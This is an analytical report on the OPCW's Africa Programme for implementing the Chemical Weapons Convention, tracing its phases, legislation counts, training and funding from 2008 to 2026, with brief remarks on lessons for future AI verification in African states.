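# The OPCW Africa Programme: its record in building capacity for the chemical weapons treaty, and what it suggests for AI verification in African states

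## What the Convention asks of a state, and why Africa received its own programme

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires states that own them to destroy them. States must also declare parts of their civilian chemical industry and open them to inspection, because many substances used to make inks, plastics and pesticides can also be used to make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the Convention. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, run the inspections and help governments apply the rules at home. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), the Convention had 193 members, or States Parties, on 31 July 2025, of which 52 were African.

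Since January 2008 the OPCW has run a separate programme for its African members, in three-year phases. The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention, or Africa Programme, helps governments write laws and trains the staff of ministries, customs services and laboratories. Its record is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Several African governments are seeking AI data centres, and if states one day agree to limit AI, the countries that host the data centres may have to help check that everyone complies. They would need laws, a responsible office and people with the right technical training, which is roughly what the OPCW has spent years trying to build in Africa for chemicals.

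### What a State Party must do

A State Party must name a national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW and with other members. According to the OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Twelfth Session* (2007), states often do this in two stages. They first name a provisional office as a contact point, which receives a budget and powers, such as the power to collect data or issue licences, only after parliament has passed a law. A country can therefore have a national authority for years that cannot compel chemical importers to provide information.

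The Convention binds states, so Article VII separately requires each one to pass a law extending the prohibitions to the people and companies under its jurisdiction, with criminal penalties. VERTIC, a London organisation, helps governments with such laws free of charge. Its guidance, *National Implementation Measures*, lists the offences a state should create, the controls it should place on chemicals, and the powers it needs to monitor industry and punish offenders.

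Under Article VI, a state must ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are used only for permitted purposes on its territory. It must declare its relevant plants, their activities and its trade in listed chemicals to the OPCW. It must also let OPCW inspectors into the plants, including for challenge inspections, which another State Party can demand if it suspects a violation. The state must protect any confidential information exchanged in the process.

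The duty to control transfers, meaning exports and imports, applies to the chemicals in the Convention's three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no civilian use, namely warfare agents such as the nerve agent sarin and their close precursors. A state must license plants that make them and notify the OPCW before a shipment crosses a border. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest commercial and serious military uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is an ink solvent and a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. States report imports and exports of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals every year. Anyone who exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the Convention first needs an assurance that the buyer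 will use it only for permitted purposes.

The ban also covers chemicals that are not in the schedules. A toxic chemical, as defined in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Chlorine, which water utilities use everywhere, is in none of the schedules, yet anyone who releases it to kill people has used a chemical weapon.

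### The initial measures

In 2013 the States Parties agreed on seven legal provisions as the minimum for a country that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plant to declare. The OPCW tracks these initial measures in every member:

1. Definitions of terms such as "chemical weapon", "toxic chemical" and "precursor", which tie the national law to the treaty.
2. A control regime for scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports of scheduled chemicals.
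3. Prohibitions on the activities that the treaty forbids.
4. Penalties for people and companies that break the law.
5. Extraterritorial reach, so that the state can prosecute its own nationals for offences they commit abroad.
6. A legal basis for regulations, so that ministries can issue the detailed rules.
7. The establishment of a national authority.

Legislation is comprehensive if it covers all seven and partial if it covers only some. Countries with declarable plants need further rules on declarations, licensing, access for inspectors and confidentiality. A state can criminalise chemical weapons and still lack working trade controls. In 2025 the OPCW found that 153 States Parties reported a full ban on chemical weapons in their own law, but only 133 to 136, depending on the chemical schedule, reported full rules on declaring transfers.

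### What the Convention offers in return

The Secretariat helps states with draft laws and national authorities under Article VII, on national implementation. Article X, on assistance and protection, lets a State Party ask for help if someone attacks or threatens it with chemical weapons, and the OPCW trains emergency crews under the same article. Article XI, on economic and technological development, gives States Parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes.

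Donors use the same headings for their funding. In March 2020, the United Kingdom pledged £300,000 for Article X projects in West, East and southern Africa and another £250,000 under Article XI for laboratories in Kenya and Nigeria, according to the OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020).

### Africa's position in 2007

Six years after the treaty took effect, two thirds of its members had not reported comprehensive legislation. In October 2003 the States Parties therefore adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). It gave every member until November 2005 to name a national authority, pass the necessary laws and send the Secretariat their full text. The Secretariat was to offer sustained technical support to any state that asked. Many states missed the deadline, and the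 States Parties extended the effort in 2005 and again in 2006.

| | World, October 2003 | World, August 2007 | Africa, August 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States Parties | 154 | 182 | 48 |
| With a national authority | 126 (82%) | 173 (95%) | 44 (92%) |
| With comprehensive legislation | 51 (33%) | 77 (42%) | 11 (23%) |

The African column comes from counting the African states on the OPCW's lists of members that still had steps to complete. Africa was close to the world average in setting up national authorities but far behind in passing laws. Outside Africa, 66 of 134 members had comprehensive legislation, about twice the share among African members.

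The Secretariat argued that the world percentages understated progress, because 28 countries had joined after 2003 and each new member without a law lowered them. That is a fair point, but the number of states with comprehensive laws rose by only 26 in four years. The Secretariat also expected progress to be harder in the remaining states, because a growing share of them had little money or staff to spare for the Convention.

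The 2007 count used an older test of what a comprehensive law contains, so it is not exactly comparable with counts made after 2013. It also depended on what governments reported, and when. In July 2007 Zambia told the Secretariat that its bill was awaiting the President's assent, and the OPCW listed the country among those without comprehensive legislation. The Government of Zambia's *Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons Act* (2007) carries an assent date of 12 April, three months earlier. The four African states without a national authority were Cape Verde, the Central African Republic, the Comoros and Mauritania. The Comoros had named an interim office but had not formally notified the OPCW, and offered to do so if it received an e-mail reminder.

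Many of the 37 African states without comprehensive laws had draft legislation. The parliaments of Burundi, Nigeria and Uganda had bills before them. Kenya had a draft but did not expect a bill in parliament until 2008 because of elections in December 2007. It still had no reported law in July 2025, when 25 of the 52 African members had comprehensive legislation.

Most of the 48 had little chemical industry. South Africa was the main exception, and a few oil and fertiliser producers, mostly in North Africa, had sizeable plants. Libya had declared chemical weapons and was preparing to destroy them. Most of the others had little that the rules on plants and inspections covered, so the Convention mainly required them to pass a law, set up an office and control chemicals crossing their borders.

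Nearly all African states had joined the Convention by mid-2007. The five exceptions were Angola, the Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Guinea-Bissau and Somalia, and all but Egypt have since joined. In July 2025, the OPCW counted only two African states outside the Convention, Egypt and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. According to *Enhancing the Role of the OPCW in Building Africa’s Capacity* (Broodryk and Stotti, 2011), Egypt insists that Israel should first join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

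### Why a state with little industry still matters

A country that makes no scheduled chemicals can still import them, pass them on or lose them to thieves. In September 2007, a Libyan official told American, British and Italian diplomats that about 700 tons of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals had entered his country from Belgium and India without any declaration, according to the US Embassy in The Hague's cable *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2007). His committee was responsible for the treaty in a country with a recent chemical weapons programme, but it did not know which companies had bought the chemicals. It could only guess from the one chemical he named, methyldiethanolamine, and from the rest of the cargo that the buyers wanted them for processing petroleum. The guess was probably right, and nothing in the cable points to a weapon.

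Non-state groups were the other worry. Rogelio Pfirter, then the OPCW's Director-General, raised it in a speech to a workshop for southern African states near Pretoria in July 2007, published in the South African Department of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Affairs on SADC workshop for States to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2007). He pointed to recent chlorine attacks in Iraq and said the "litmus test" of implementation was whether a state could detect, pursue and prosecute a breach by its own nationals or on its own territory. Chlorine is not on the Convention's schedules, so a customs officer checking cargo against them would not have stopped it. A general ban with penalties, and police who know about it, would have been more useful. Pfirter added that United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliged every UN member to keep such weapons from non-state groups, so one law could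 serve both the Convention and the resolution.

Broodryk and Stotti, writing for the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research body, made a similar case about trafficking. They thought most African states would do better with a single law covering nuclear, biological and chemical materials, as in South Africa, than with a separate statute for each treaty.

### Low priority, and the case for a programme

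None of this made the Convention urgent for an African cabinet. The risk was small in any given year and would often fall on some other country, while passing a law took parliamentary time and a working national authority needed salaries. Pfirter conceded in the same speech that many African states "understandably" put social and economic development first. In 2025 the OPCW attributed missing laws to more pressing business, elections that bring in ministers who have never heard of the treaty, poor coordination between ministries, the departure of staff who know the files' history, and, in a few countries, the lack of anyone able to draft the text.

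The controls also met with some suspicion. Sue van der Merwe, South Africa's deputy foreign minister, told the same workshop that measures against proliferation must not become a way of denying developing countries the technology they need. Broodryk and Stotti concluded that anyone promoting the Convention in Africa should talk about development at least as much as about security.

Pfirter therefore proposed a programme that would help African members with laws and national authorities. It would also widen the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry, so that these members got "concrete benefits" from belonging. The programme did not bring a large increase in funding at first. Pfirter said it would draw on the regular budget and build on existing activities in a more structured way, with voluntary contributions paying for anything extra.

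The programme had plenty of earlier work to build on. In the first seven months of 2007 alone, the Secretariat's calendar included a workshop for Liberian parliamentarians, a technical visit to Malawi and meetings in Nairobi, Rabat, Algiers and Tshwane. That year the OPCW complained that expertise kept disappearing as trained officials changed jobs, and it wanted the people it trained to be able to train their successors. *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa* (OPCW, 2008) gives the programme's purpose as "strategic direction" for the Secretariat's work with African members.

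An OPCW office in Africa had been on the agenda for some time. In July Pfirter said that the programme could start while states were still considering the office. In a cable of 4 October, the US Embassy in The Hague described the programme as a substitute for the office. African delegations mostly supported the proposal when the OPCW's Executive Council met from 25 to 28 September. Donor governments, including the United States, added wording on its budgetary implications and secured a place in later consultations.

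In the same week's budget talks, South Africa and Iran wanted part of a €570,000 surplus to go to international cooperation. The whole sum went to inspector training and equipment, but the Secretariat found about €30,000 elsewhere for internships and research projects. The Director-General's note setting up the Africa Programme is dated 26 September 2007. Work began on 1 January 2008, with an initial term of three years.

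## The programme's seven phases, 2008 to 2028

The Director-General's founding note also asked the Secretariat to find a way of assessing the programme's activities at the end of its first term. The OPCW has since extended the programme six times, each time by three years. In 2013 the OPCW still planned to decide at the end of the next phase whether the programme needed to continue, but by 2016 it was asking only what the next phase needed and how to improve it.

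| Phase | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | One plan for the OPCW's existing work with African members |
| 2011–2013 | Three broad objectives; regional projects for emergency crews; first pairing of national authorities |
| 2014–2016 | Regional cooperation becomes a fourth objective; more e-learning |
| 2017–2019 | Seven narrower objectives with baseline counts; a first Steering Committee |
| 2020–2022 | Online courses; special projects for donors; a revived Steering Committee |
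| 2023–2025 | Numerical targets for results; duties for trainees and national authorities |
| 2026–2028 | New plan before the Executive Council in March 2026 |

### Broad aims, 2008 to 2016

The Director-General wanted the Secretariat to use the first phase to give existing work more structure and to reach people outside government, such as journalists, academics and civil society groups. After an assessment in late 2010, the Secretariat revised the objectives to give the programme "more relevance, focus, and scope", as the OPCW put it. The three objectives for 2011–2013 were still very broad: full implementation of the Convention in Africa, more African participation in the OPCW's activities, and membership for the African states that had not yet joined.

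The Secretariat pursued them by opening more places to Africans in its existing courses and starting some new projects. In 2011 it paired the national authorities of Algeria and Niger so that one could learn from the other, and it began regional projects to train emergency crews. The OPCW's 2013 review counted 1,570 participants at 100 events, more than half of them at events on national implementation.

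For the third phase, the Secretariat kept the three objectives and added a fourth, on regional cooperation. It explained the change with the same phrase about relevance, focus and scope. The OPCW's *The Third Phase of the Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa* (2014) lists largely familiar obstacles: scarce money and staff, ill-informed politicians and delayed laws. Many national authorities also did not know what help the OPCW offered.

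Some of the new activities addressed these problems directly. The Secretariat planned to help a few national authorities draw up plans for lobbying their own ministers and parliaments. It also offered two pairings of national authorities a year and put some of its e-learning modules on DVD for offices with unreliable internet connections. But the plan mainly listed events for each year and set no target for how many states should have a law or working trade controls by the end of 2016.

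Participation figures from this period are only a rough guide. In 2016 the OPCW gave totals of 844 participants and 34 events for the third phase, but its figures for the three areas of work add up to 871 participants and 55 events. Another 633 Africans took part in courses that the OPCW ran for all regions.

### Narrower objectives, 2017 to 2019

By then the Secretariat was moving all its assistance to results-based management, which means deciding what change it wants and measuring progress from a baseline. The fourth phase therefore had seven objectives that were more specific than those of earlier phases. They covered national laws, controls on chemical transfers, national plans for protection against chemical attack, emergency response, the safe management of chemicals, laboratories, and peaceful uses of chemistry.

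The Secretariat dropped the objective of bringing in new members. There was probably little left to do on that objective, since all but two African states had joined the treaty by August 2016.

Annual reports now gave counts of states before and after the year's work. The OPCW's *Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017), for example, reports that the number of African states without a draft law fell from 14 to 11. Other counts mainly recorded activity. Among states without comprehensive laws, the number that had "sensitised" officials and other interested groups to the need for one rose from 10 to 17, which shows that meetings took place but not that these states were any closer to passing a law.

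The plan also provided for a Steering Committee of African states and donors. It first met on 2 July 2018, ten years after the programme began, with representatives of Algeria, Kenya, Morocco, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. The OPCW reported, with unusual frankness for an official document, that the committee saw problems with African states' ownership of the programme and with its suitability for them. The committee wanted the Secretariat to understand their needs better, partly to attract donors.

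The committee seems to have lapsed soon afterwards. The OPCW called a June 2020 meeting the committee's "inaugural" one, and in 2023 it said the committee had been "reactivated" in the fifth phase.

### How the Secretariat designs a phase

Planning a phase takes about a year. For the fifth phase, the Secretariat surveyed African members about their needs from February to April 2019. In June their national authorities discussed the answers in Addis Ababa and agreed on the objectives. The Director-General appointed a coordinator in September, and consultations with African diplomats in The Hague and Brussels continued through the autumn. The national authorities approved the concept at their annual meeting in The Hague in November, and a note describing it went to the Executive Council in March 2020. The Secretariat followed nearly the same calendar in 2022 for the sixth phase and in 2025 for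 the seventh.

The Council has a small part in this. Every phase since the second has begun on 1 January, before the Council had considered the full plan. The Council then "notes" the plan without a vote. African governments have much more influence, through the survey and the meetings.

Most of the people consulted work in national authorities or represent their countries at the OPCW. They are well placed to say which courses they want, but may be less likely to ask whether more courses are what is needed, or to speak for the finance ministries and parliaments whose decisions often cause delays.

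### The pandemic and the fifth phase, 2020 to 2022

The fifth phase had eight objectives. The Secretariat made the effectiveness of national authorities a separate objective, merged the two objectives on protection and emergency response, and added one on partnerships and making the programme better known. It also required trainees to carry out an action plan after each course.

Ten weeks into the phase, in March 2020, the Secretariat suspended all its courses because of COVID-19. In May it began converting them for online use, and by August it had redesigned or created nearly 20. The first in-person activity after the suspension was a fellowship for one Zimbabwean chemist at the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, which began on 30 August 2021. In-person courses returned gradually from late March 2022.

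Attendance rose during the pandemic. In the first eight months of 2021 the OPCW trained about 550 Africans from 33 countries, compared with an earlier average of about 400 in a full year. In the same months of 2022 it trained 625 from 42 countries. Online courses probably explain much of the increase, since they require no flights, hotels or visas. Someone who attends a webinar counts the same in these figures as someone who spends two weeks in a laboratory.

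In September 2022 the OPCW expected the phase to end with a total of 155 activities and about 2,750 participants from 44 African states. The activities included 48 on emergency response, about 40 on national implementation (including the work of national authorities), 22 on chemical safety and security, and 19 for laboratories, but only seven on controlling transfers across borders.

The African group of States Parties named the revived Steering Committee's ten African members each year, and donors attended as observers. The committee was to meet twice a year, and Sudan, Kenya and Cameroon chaired it in turn. This arrangement gave African governments a clearer lead than in 2018, when two of the six countries taking part were donors.

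### Targets and duties, 2023 to 2025

For the sixth phase the Secretariat returned to seven objectives by merging the two on national implementation and national authorities. The OPCW's *The Sixth Phase of the Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa* (2023) lists them as follows, in slightly shortened form:

1. Advance national implementation of the Convention.
2. Strengthen controls on toxic chemicals that cross borders.
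3. Improve protection against chemical incidents and attacks, and the response to them.
4. Raise standards of chemical safety and security.
5. Strengthen chemical laboratories.
6. Promote knowledge of peaceful chemistry.
7. Make the programme better known, and involve more partners.

These were much the same subjects as before. The larger change was that the programme would now aim at its intended impact "rather than just the output delivery", meaning the courses themselves. For each objective, the Secretariat set out its activities, the short-term results it expected and the lasting change that should follow, usually with a target number of states. For instance, it wanted 28 African states to have comprehensive legislation by the end of 2025, up from 23 in January 2023.

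The Secretariat could not produce such changes alone, so the plan gave duties to three groups:

- **The Secretariat** would run the courses and give every participant a basic plan for following up. It would help with the follow-up on request, where feasible, and it would raise money and report on progress.
- **Trainees** would report to their national authority, pass on what they had learned and contribute to related work at home.
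- **National authorities** would nominate suitable people, keep a database of everyone the OPCW had trained and make use of their skills. They would also tell the Secretariat what had come of the training.

This division of work makes sense because the OPCW cannot order a customs service to use an officer it has trained, but for the same reason it cannot enforce the duties. The Secretariat listed most of those duties again among the assumptions the plan's success depended on, along with the hope that employers would give trainees permission, rooms and equipment for follow-up work.

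The Secretariat also set many targets as if every course would work. It planned to train staff from ten hospitals, expected ten hospitals to gain the necessary skills, and set a long-term target of ten states with hospitals able to receive victims of a chemical emergency. Equal numbers at each step would make it easy to treat a completed course as a lasting result. The legislation target was better, since a law either covers the initial measures or does not. The chemical safety target was also more cautious, with 30 states taking part and 15 expected to improve their practices.

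In the year to May 2025, during the sixth phase, the OPCW held 58 activities for some 850 Africans from 46 countries, about twice the annual attendance of the fourth phase. The Secretariat promised to assess the sixth phase's impact with national authorities one year after the phase ends, so around the end of 2026.

### Emergency-response training and CHEMEX Africa

Emergency response had the most activities in the fifth phase. The Secretariat trains firefighters, police officers, soldiers and medical staff to work in areas contaminated by chemical weapons or industrial accidents. Accidents are much more likely in most African countries, so the training is useful even to governments that see chemical weapons as a remote threat.

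South Africa has hosted a course for African instructors since 2005. In the second phase the Secretariat added regional projects, whose trainees were supposed to teach their colleagues at home. Visa problems kept participants from two of the five invited countries away from a basic course for English-speaking West Africa, held in Kruševac, Serbia, in September 2012. After two to three years of such projects in three parts of Africa, the OPCW had "no evidence" that any trainee had organised a course at home.

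The Secretariat used training cycles more in the third phase. A group of 28 emergency workers from North Africa took a basic course in Algeria in 2015, then an advanced course in Oman and a final exercise in Jordan in 2016. Such cycles let trainees practise what they have learned, though each one reaches few people.

East Africa has the best record of handing over teaching to local staff. In 2016 the Secretariat started courses at a military-style rapid deployment centre in Jinja, Uganda, with British and Czech support. Ten East African instructors completed their training in 2017. For the October 2018 course, the OPCW planned to use only regional instructors, supervised by its own staff and Czech specialists. The centre held its seventh course in December 2024. Outside help continued, and in April 2025 the OPCW and a Czech fire service institute ran an online refresher course for the instructors.

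During the fifth phase, the Secretariat tried a different approach in southern Africa. With British support, it developed an online questionnaire that governments can use to assess their chemical risks and their ability to respond. A government that uses it at least learns what it lacks before it asks for a course. By August 2022, 15 southern African states had begun using the questionnaire, and 11 of them had drawn up improvements with the help of OPCW experts.

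CHEMEX Africa, a chemical emergency exercise for countries across the continent, was a larger undertaking. The Secretariat proposed it in 2020 with an estimated budget of EUR 405,900. It took place in Algeria with support from the gendarmerie's forensic institute.

In the sixth phase the Secretariat aimed to train 300 emergency workers from 35 states. It also added subjects beyond first response. Hospital staff learned to receive chemical casualties at courses in Morocco in June 2024 and Kenya in May 2025. Between October 2024 and April 2025, police and other investigators from French-speaking countries learned to manage an incident site, collect samples and record who had handled the evidence. The practical parts took place at a counter-terrorism academy in Jacqueville, Côte d'Ivoire. This training supports the prosecutions needed to enforce the Convention's criminal penalties, which ordinary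 rescue courses do not cover.

### Who pays

The OPCW's regular budget, to which all members contribute, has paid for most of the programme, as Pfirter had planned. The voluntary contributions come from individual governments and the European Union, in money or in kind, and African states often help by hosting events. The amounts are modest. For the third phase, the OPCW allocated EUR 992,000 from the regular budget and EUR 586,000 from voluntary contributions, or about EUR 11,000 a year for each of the 48 participating states.

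Voluntary contributions can vary considerably between phases. The second phase received EUR 1,165,140, about twice as much as the third. One of the second phase's larger sources was a Norwegian grant that ran from 2011 to 2013.

The OPCW later calculated that the regular budget had covered 83% of the programme's costs from 2014 to 2019. That is hard to reconcile with the regular budget's share of only 63% in the third phase. Both figures can be right if spending from the regular budget in the fourth phase was at least nearly double that in the third. Otherwise the later calculation must have included costs that the earlier one left out.

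To attract more money, the Secretariat drew up eight special projects in 2020, worth EUR 1.2 million in total, and invited donors to choose among them. The United States soon paid for a course for customs laboratories. In April 2021 the Secretariat presented two other projects to the Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds work against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Canada offered to pay for both in July, and in March 2022 it gave EUR 394,830 for CHEMEX Africa and covered the full cost of a training project for customs academies.

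France supported a project that was not on the original list. It gave EUR 200,000 in October 2021 and another EUR 300,000 in April 2022 to help French-speaking West African states prepare for chemical incidents and attacks, including attacks by non-state groups. By August 2022, seven of the ten projects then proposed had full funding, and the Secretariat had received EUR 1.45 million, or 84% of the amount it wanted.

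Donors' preferences affect what gets done first. In September 2021, four of the original eight projects still had no funding. These included both projects for African parliamentary institutions, which together would have cost only EUR 113,300, although missing laws were the programme's oldest problem. The Secretariat can partly offset this by using its regular budget to pay for work that no donor has chosen. The Secretariat announced a second set of ten projects in mid-2024.

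### The seventh phase, 2026 to 2028

The Secretariat began designing the seventh phase with a survey in March 2025 and planned to discuss the results at a regional meeting in Tunis that June. The Director-General's note on the new phase is dated 19 February 2026. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), the Council considered and noted it at its session of 10 to 13 March. Rwanda spoke for the African group, and Tunisia and Tanzania also made statements. The report does not list the phase's objectives or targets.

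The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Twenty-Fourth Regional Meeting of National Authorities* (2026) sets out the agenda for the next regional meeting, in Monrovia from 9 to 11 June 2026. The session on the new phase covers "priorities, outcomes, outputs, and progress", so the Secretariat still separates what it delivers from what changes. Other sessions cover draft laws, the pairing of national authorities, and whether customs trainees have carried out the plans they made after their courses. The Secretariat also asked countries giving presentations to describe what they had done as a result of OPCW training.

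The agenda also includes new technology. Morocco had already hosted an OPCW conference in October 2024 on how AI could help or hinder the Convention, and about 50 of the 190 participants were African. The conference did not deal with checking how states or companies use AI.

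## Implementing laws: slow progress towards a target of 28 states

When the sixth phase began in January 2023, 23 of the 52 African States Parties had comprehensive laws, ten had partial legislation and 19 had reported none, according to the OPCW. The target was 28 states with comprehensive laws by the end of 2025, so five more had to pass them.

In April 2025 Odette Melono, the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, told a conference in Windhoek, Namibia, that only 48% of African members had enacted the relevant legislation. The OPCW reported her as saying that the other 27 had partial laws or none, so the 48% refers only to the 25 of 52 members with comprehensive laws. On 31 July 2025 the OPCW also counted 25 states with comprehensive laws, along with 11 with partial laws and 16 with none reported. If partial laws are included, 36 African states, or 69%, had legislated.

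The programme probably missed its target. To meet it, three more states would have had to complete their laws in the last five months of 2025, after only two had done so in the previous 30 months. The OPCW takes its yearly count at the end of July, so no count falls on the deadline, and we found no African total for December 2025 or for 2026.

| Date | Africa, comprehensive | Africa, partial | Africa, none reported | World, comprehensive |
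|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 (older test) | 11 of 48 | – | – | 77 of 182 |
| 2013 | – | – | – | 107 of 189 |
| January 2023 | 23 of 52 | 10 | 19 | – |
| July 2024 | 25 of 52 (inferred) | – | – | 128 of 193 |
| July 2025 | 25 of 52 | 11 | 16 | 130 of 193 |

The African figure for July 2024 is inferred from the world totals. The OPCW counted 128 comprehensive laws worldwide that month and 130 a year later, and it names the Philippines and Samoa as new additions. Africa's total therefore did not change that year, unless a loss elsewhere offset an African gain. If it did not change, both of the sixth phase's additions came in its first year and a half.

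Progress continued at about the same rate as before. Africa gained 12 comprehensive laws in the fifteen and a half years to January 2023, or roughly three every four years, and two in the next two and a half years. The target required more than twice that rate. As a very rough extrapolation, the remaining 27 states would need until about 2060 at the old rate.

### Africa and the other regions

Africa has the lowest share of comprehensive laws among the OPCW's five regional groups, though Latin America and the Caribbean is not far ahead.

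| Region, July 2025 | Comprehensive | Partial | None reported | Share comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Western Europe and others | 26 | 3 | 0 | 90% |
| Asia | 38 | 11 | 7 | 68% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 18 | 11 | 4 | 55% |
| Africa | 25 | 11 | 16 | 48% |
| World | 130 | 36 | 27 | 67% |

In Africa, 27 states lack comprehensive legislation. Of these, 11 have partial laws and 16 have reported no law at all. The worldwide total of states that have reported no law is also 27, so African states make up 59% of that group, compared with just over a quarter of the OPCW's members.

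African states have adopted comprehensive laws at about the same pace as other members, but they have not caught up. In August 2007, 23% of African states had such laws, compared with 49% of members elsewhere. In July 2025, the shares were 48% and 74%. The gap was about 26 percentage points both times, although the two counts used different tests.

The three Western states that have yet to pass an implementing law are Andorra, Iceland and San Marino. All three are rich and have working parliaments, and the OPCW attributes their delay to difficulty in making the law a priority. A small country with no obvious chemical weapons problem can evidently put the law off for decades even when it has the money and lawyers to write it. Poverty may lengthen the delay in Africa, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

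### How far to trust the count

The OPCW relies on governments to report their own laws. Each spring the Secretariat sends every member a diplomatic note with forms to fill in, and if a government does not reply, its recorded status generally stays the same. Replies rose from 53 in 2014 to 136 in 2025, so some of the worldwide gain since 2013 probably comes from governments reporting laws they already had.

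African states with no reported laws are the least likely to send updates. In the year to July 2025, only six of these 16 states sent one, compared with 15 of the 25 with comprehensive laws and nine of the 11 with partial laws. Benin, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Somalia and Tanzania have never made the required Article VII submission on their legal measures. The OPCW's latest update on Equatorial Guinea dates from 2007.

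A few laws may therefore exist without the OPCW knowing about them, as Zambia's did for at least three months in 2007. Some governments told the Secretariat that they did not have complete information about their own laws on chemical weapons. The OPCW partly blames poor coordination, because a ministry may change the rules without telling the national authority.

Unreported laws probably explain little of the African gap, though. Fifteen of the 16 states have told the OPCW that they have a draft law, and a government with a complete law would have little reason to write another.

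The count may also overstate how complete some states' laws are. The Comoros and Lesotho are in the comprehensive group, but their last updates date from 2011 and 2012, before the States Parties agreed on the initial measures. Some governments have reported less complete laws than they reported earlier, and the Secretariat has had to ask which version was right.

Classifying a law also takes some judgement. A country may ban chemical weapons in its general penal code, where a definition of "precursor" would look out of place. Another may have a clause that gives treaty terms the same meaning in national law. If a law has neither the definitions nor such a clause, the Secretariat asks how the treaty's terms apply in that country before classifying the law.

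### What help a government can get

A government usually starts by sending a draft law to the Secretariat, whose staff compare each provision with the Convention, point out gaps and contradictions, and check that the draft covers all the initial measures. In the year to July 2025, they reviewed draft or existing laws from six countries, three of them African.

The Secretariat may then hold a national legislative review forum, where officials chosen by the government go through the comments with the Secretariat's staff and agree on next steps, including revising the draft. The plan for the sixth phase provided for forums with six African states. The Secretariat held two in the year to May 2025, for São Tomé and Príncipe and for Namibia.

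When a bill is close to adoption, the Secretariat can invite the people who will decide whether it passes to the Netherlands, through its Influential Visitors Programme. The visitors tour the OPCW's headquarters and technology centre, ask questions about the bill and get advice on how to argue for it at home. In July 2025 the Marshall Islands sent a delegation that included three members of parliament and presented a timetable for adopting its bill. This was only the programme's seventh session, and the only one in the year to that month. The OPCW had planned visits by three African states between 2023 and 2025. The same plan included outreach to ministers and parliamentarians in 15 African states, and workshops in 15 states on how a law helps against threats from non-state groups.

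Some of the help is organised by language and legal tradition. In the year to July 2025 the Secretariat signed a cooperation agreement with the Community of Portuguese-Speaking Countries, partly to advance implementing laws. Six of the Community's members are African, and of these only Cabo Verde has comprehensive legislation. A law drafted for one of the other five may need less rewriting to suit the rest than a model from an English-speaking country would.

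For the regional meeting in Monrovia in June 2026, the OPCW scheduled a session on drafting and enacting laws, with one country presenting its experience. It scheduled another on the overlap between the Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540, which gives ministries a second reason to finish their laws.

All of this help is voluntary, and none of it gives the Secretariat influence over a parliament's timetable. The visits and outreach come closest, because they reach the people who set the timetable.

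### Namibia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Seychelles

Namibia became one of the Convention's first members on 29 April 1997. It has a national authority, under the Ministry of Mines and Energy, but only partial legislation. In April 2025 the Secretariat commented on Namibia's draft of a fuller law and held a review forum with Namibian officials. On 28 April, Namibia began hosting the OPCW's conference in Windhoek for African states without comprehensive laws.

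Delegates compared their experiences and received advice on their own drafts. The Secretariat also tried out role plays and invented scenarios. Some showed why a prosecutor needs a national law to bring a case, and others let delegates practise answering colleagues who think no law is necessary. This seems a sensible use of two days, since most delegations already had a draft and had to persuade somebody at home to act on it. The Secretariat planned similar conferences for Asia in 2025 and for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2026.

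The OPCW reports in two separate documents that 23 states attended, while The Namibian's *Namibia hosts regional conference to advance chemical weapons legislation* gives the number as 27 African states. The OPCW's figure is more likely to be right, because the OPCW organised the event and wrote its reports afterwards. There are 27 African states without comprehensive laws, so the newspaper's figure may be the number that the OPCW invited.

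Natangwe Ithete, Namibia's deputy prime minister and minister for mines, opened the conference and called for a collective commitment to the Convention. He said that fully implementing it was crucial for Namibia's security and public safety and would support its development. In his reported remarks, he did not explain why Namibia had not finished its own law after 28 years.

In July 2025 Namibia was still in the partial group, although it had sent the OPCW new or updated legal texts during the year. There has been no sign since then that parliament has passed the fuller law.

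São Tomé and Príncipe, a member since October 2003, went through the same process eight months earlier. The Secretariat commented on its draft in August 2024 and held a review forum with its officials in September. That year the country also sent the OPCW the text of implementing legislation for the first time, and the OPCW now lists the country as having partial legislation. If the text was an old law, the country may have moved up a category just by submitting it.

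Seychelles joined on the same day as Namibia. It received comments on its draft in November 2024, but the OPCW mentions no review forum there in the following months. In July 2025 it too had partial legislation and a draft.

The three countries had between three and 11 months to act on the Secretariat's comments, which is not long for any parliament. The African total would have reached the target of 28 only if every draft that the Secretariat reviewed that year had become law by December.

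### Why drafts do not become laws

Of the 27 African states without comprehensive legislation, all but Eritrea and Rwanda have reported a draft. But the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned their earlier drafts and are starting again.

Some of the drafts are old. Of the three countries with bills before parliament in 2007, Burundi and Uganda now have comprehensive laws, but Nigeria has only a partial one. Nigeria and Kenya still have drafts under consideration. The OPCW says some drafts around the world have been stuck for years.

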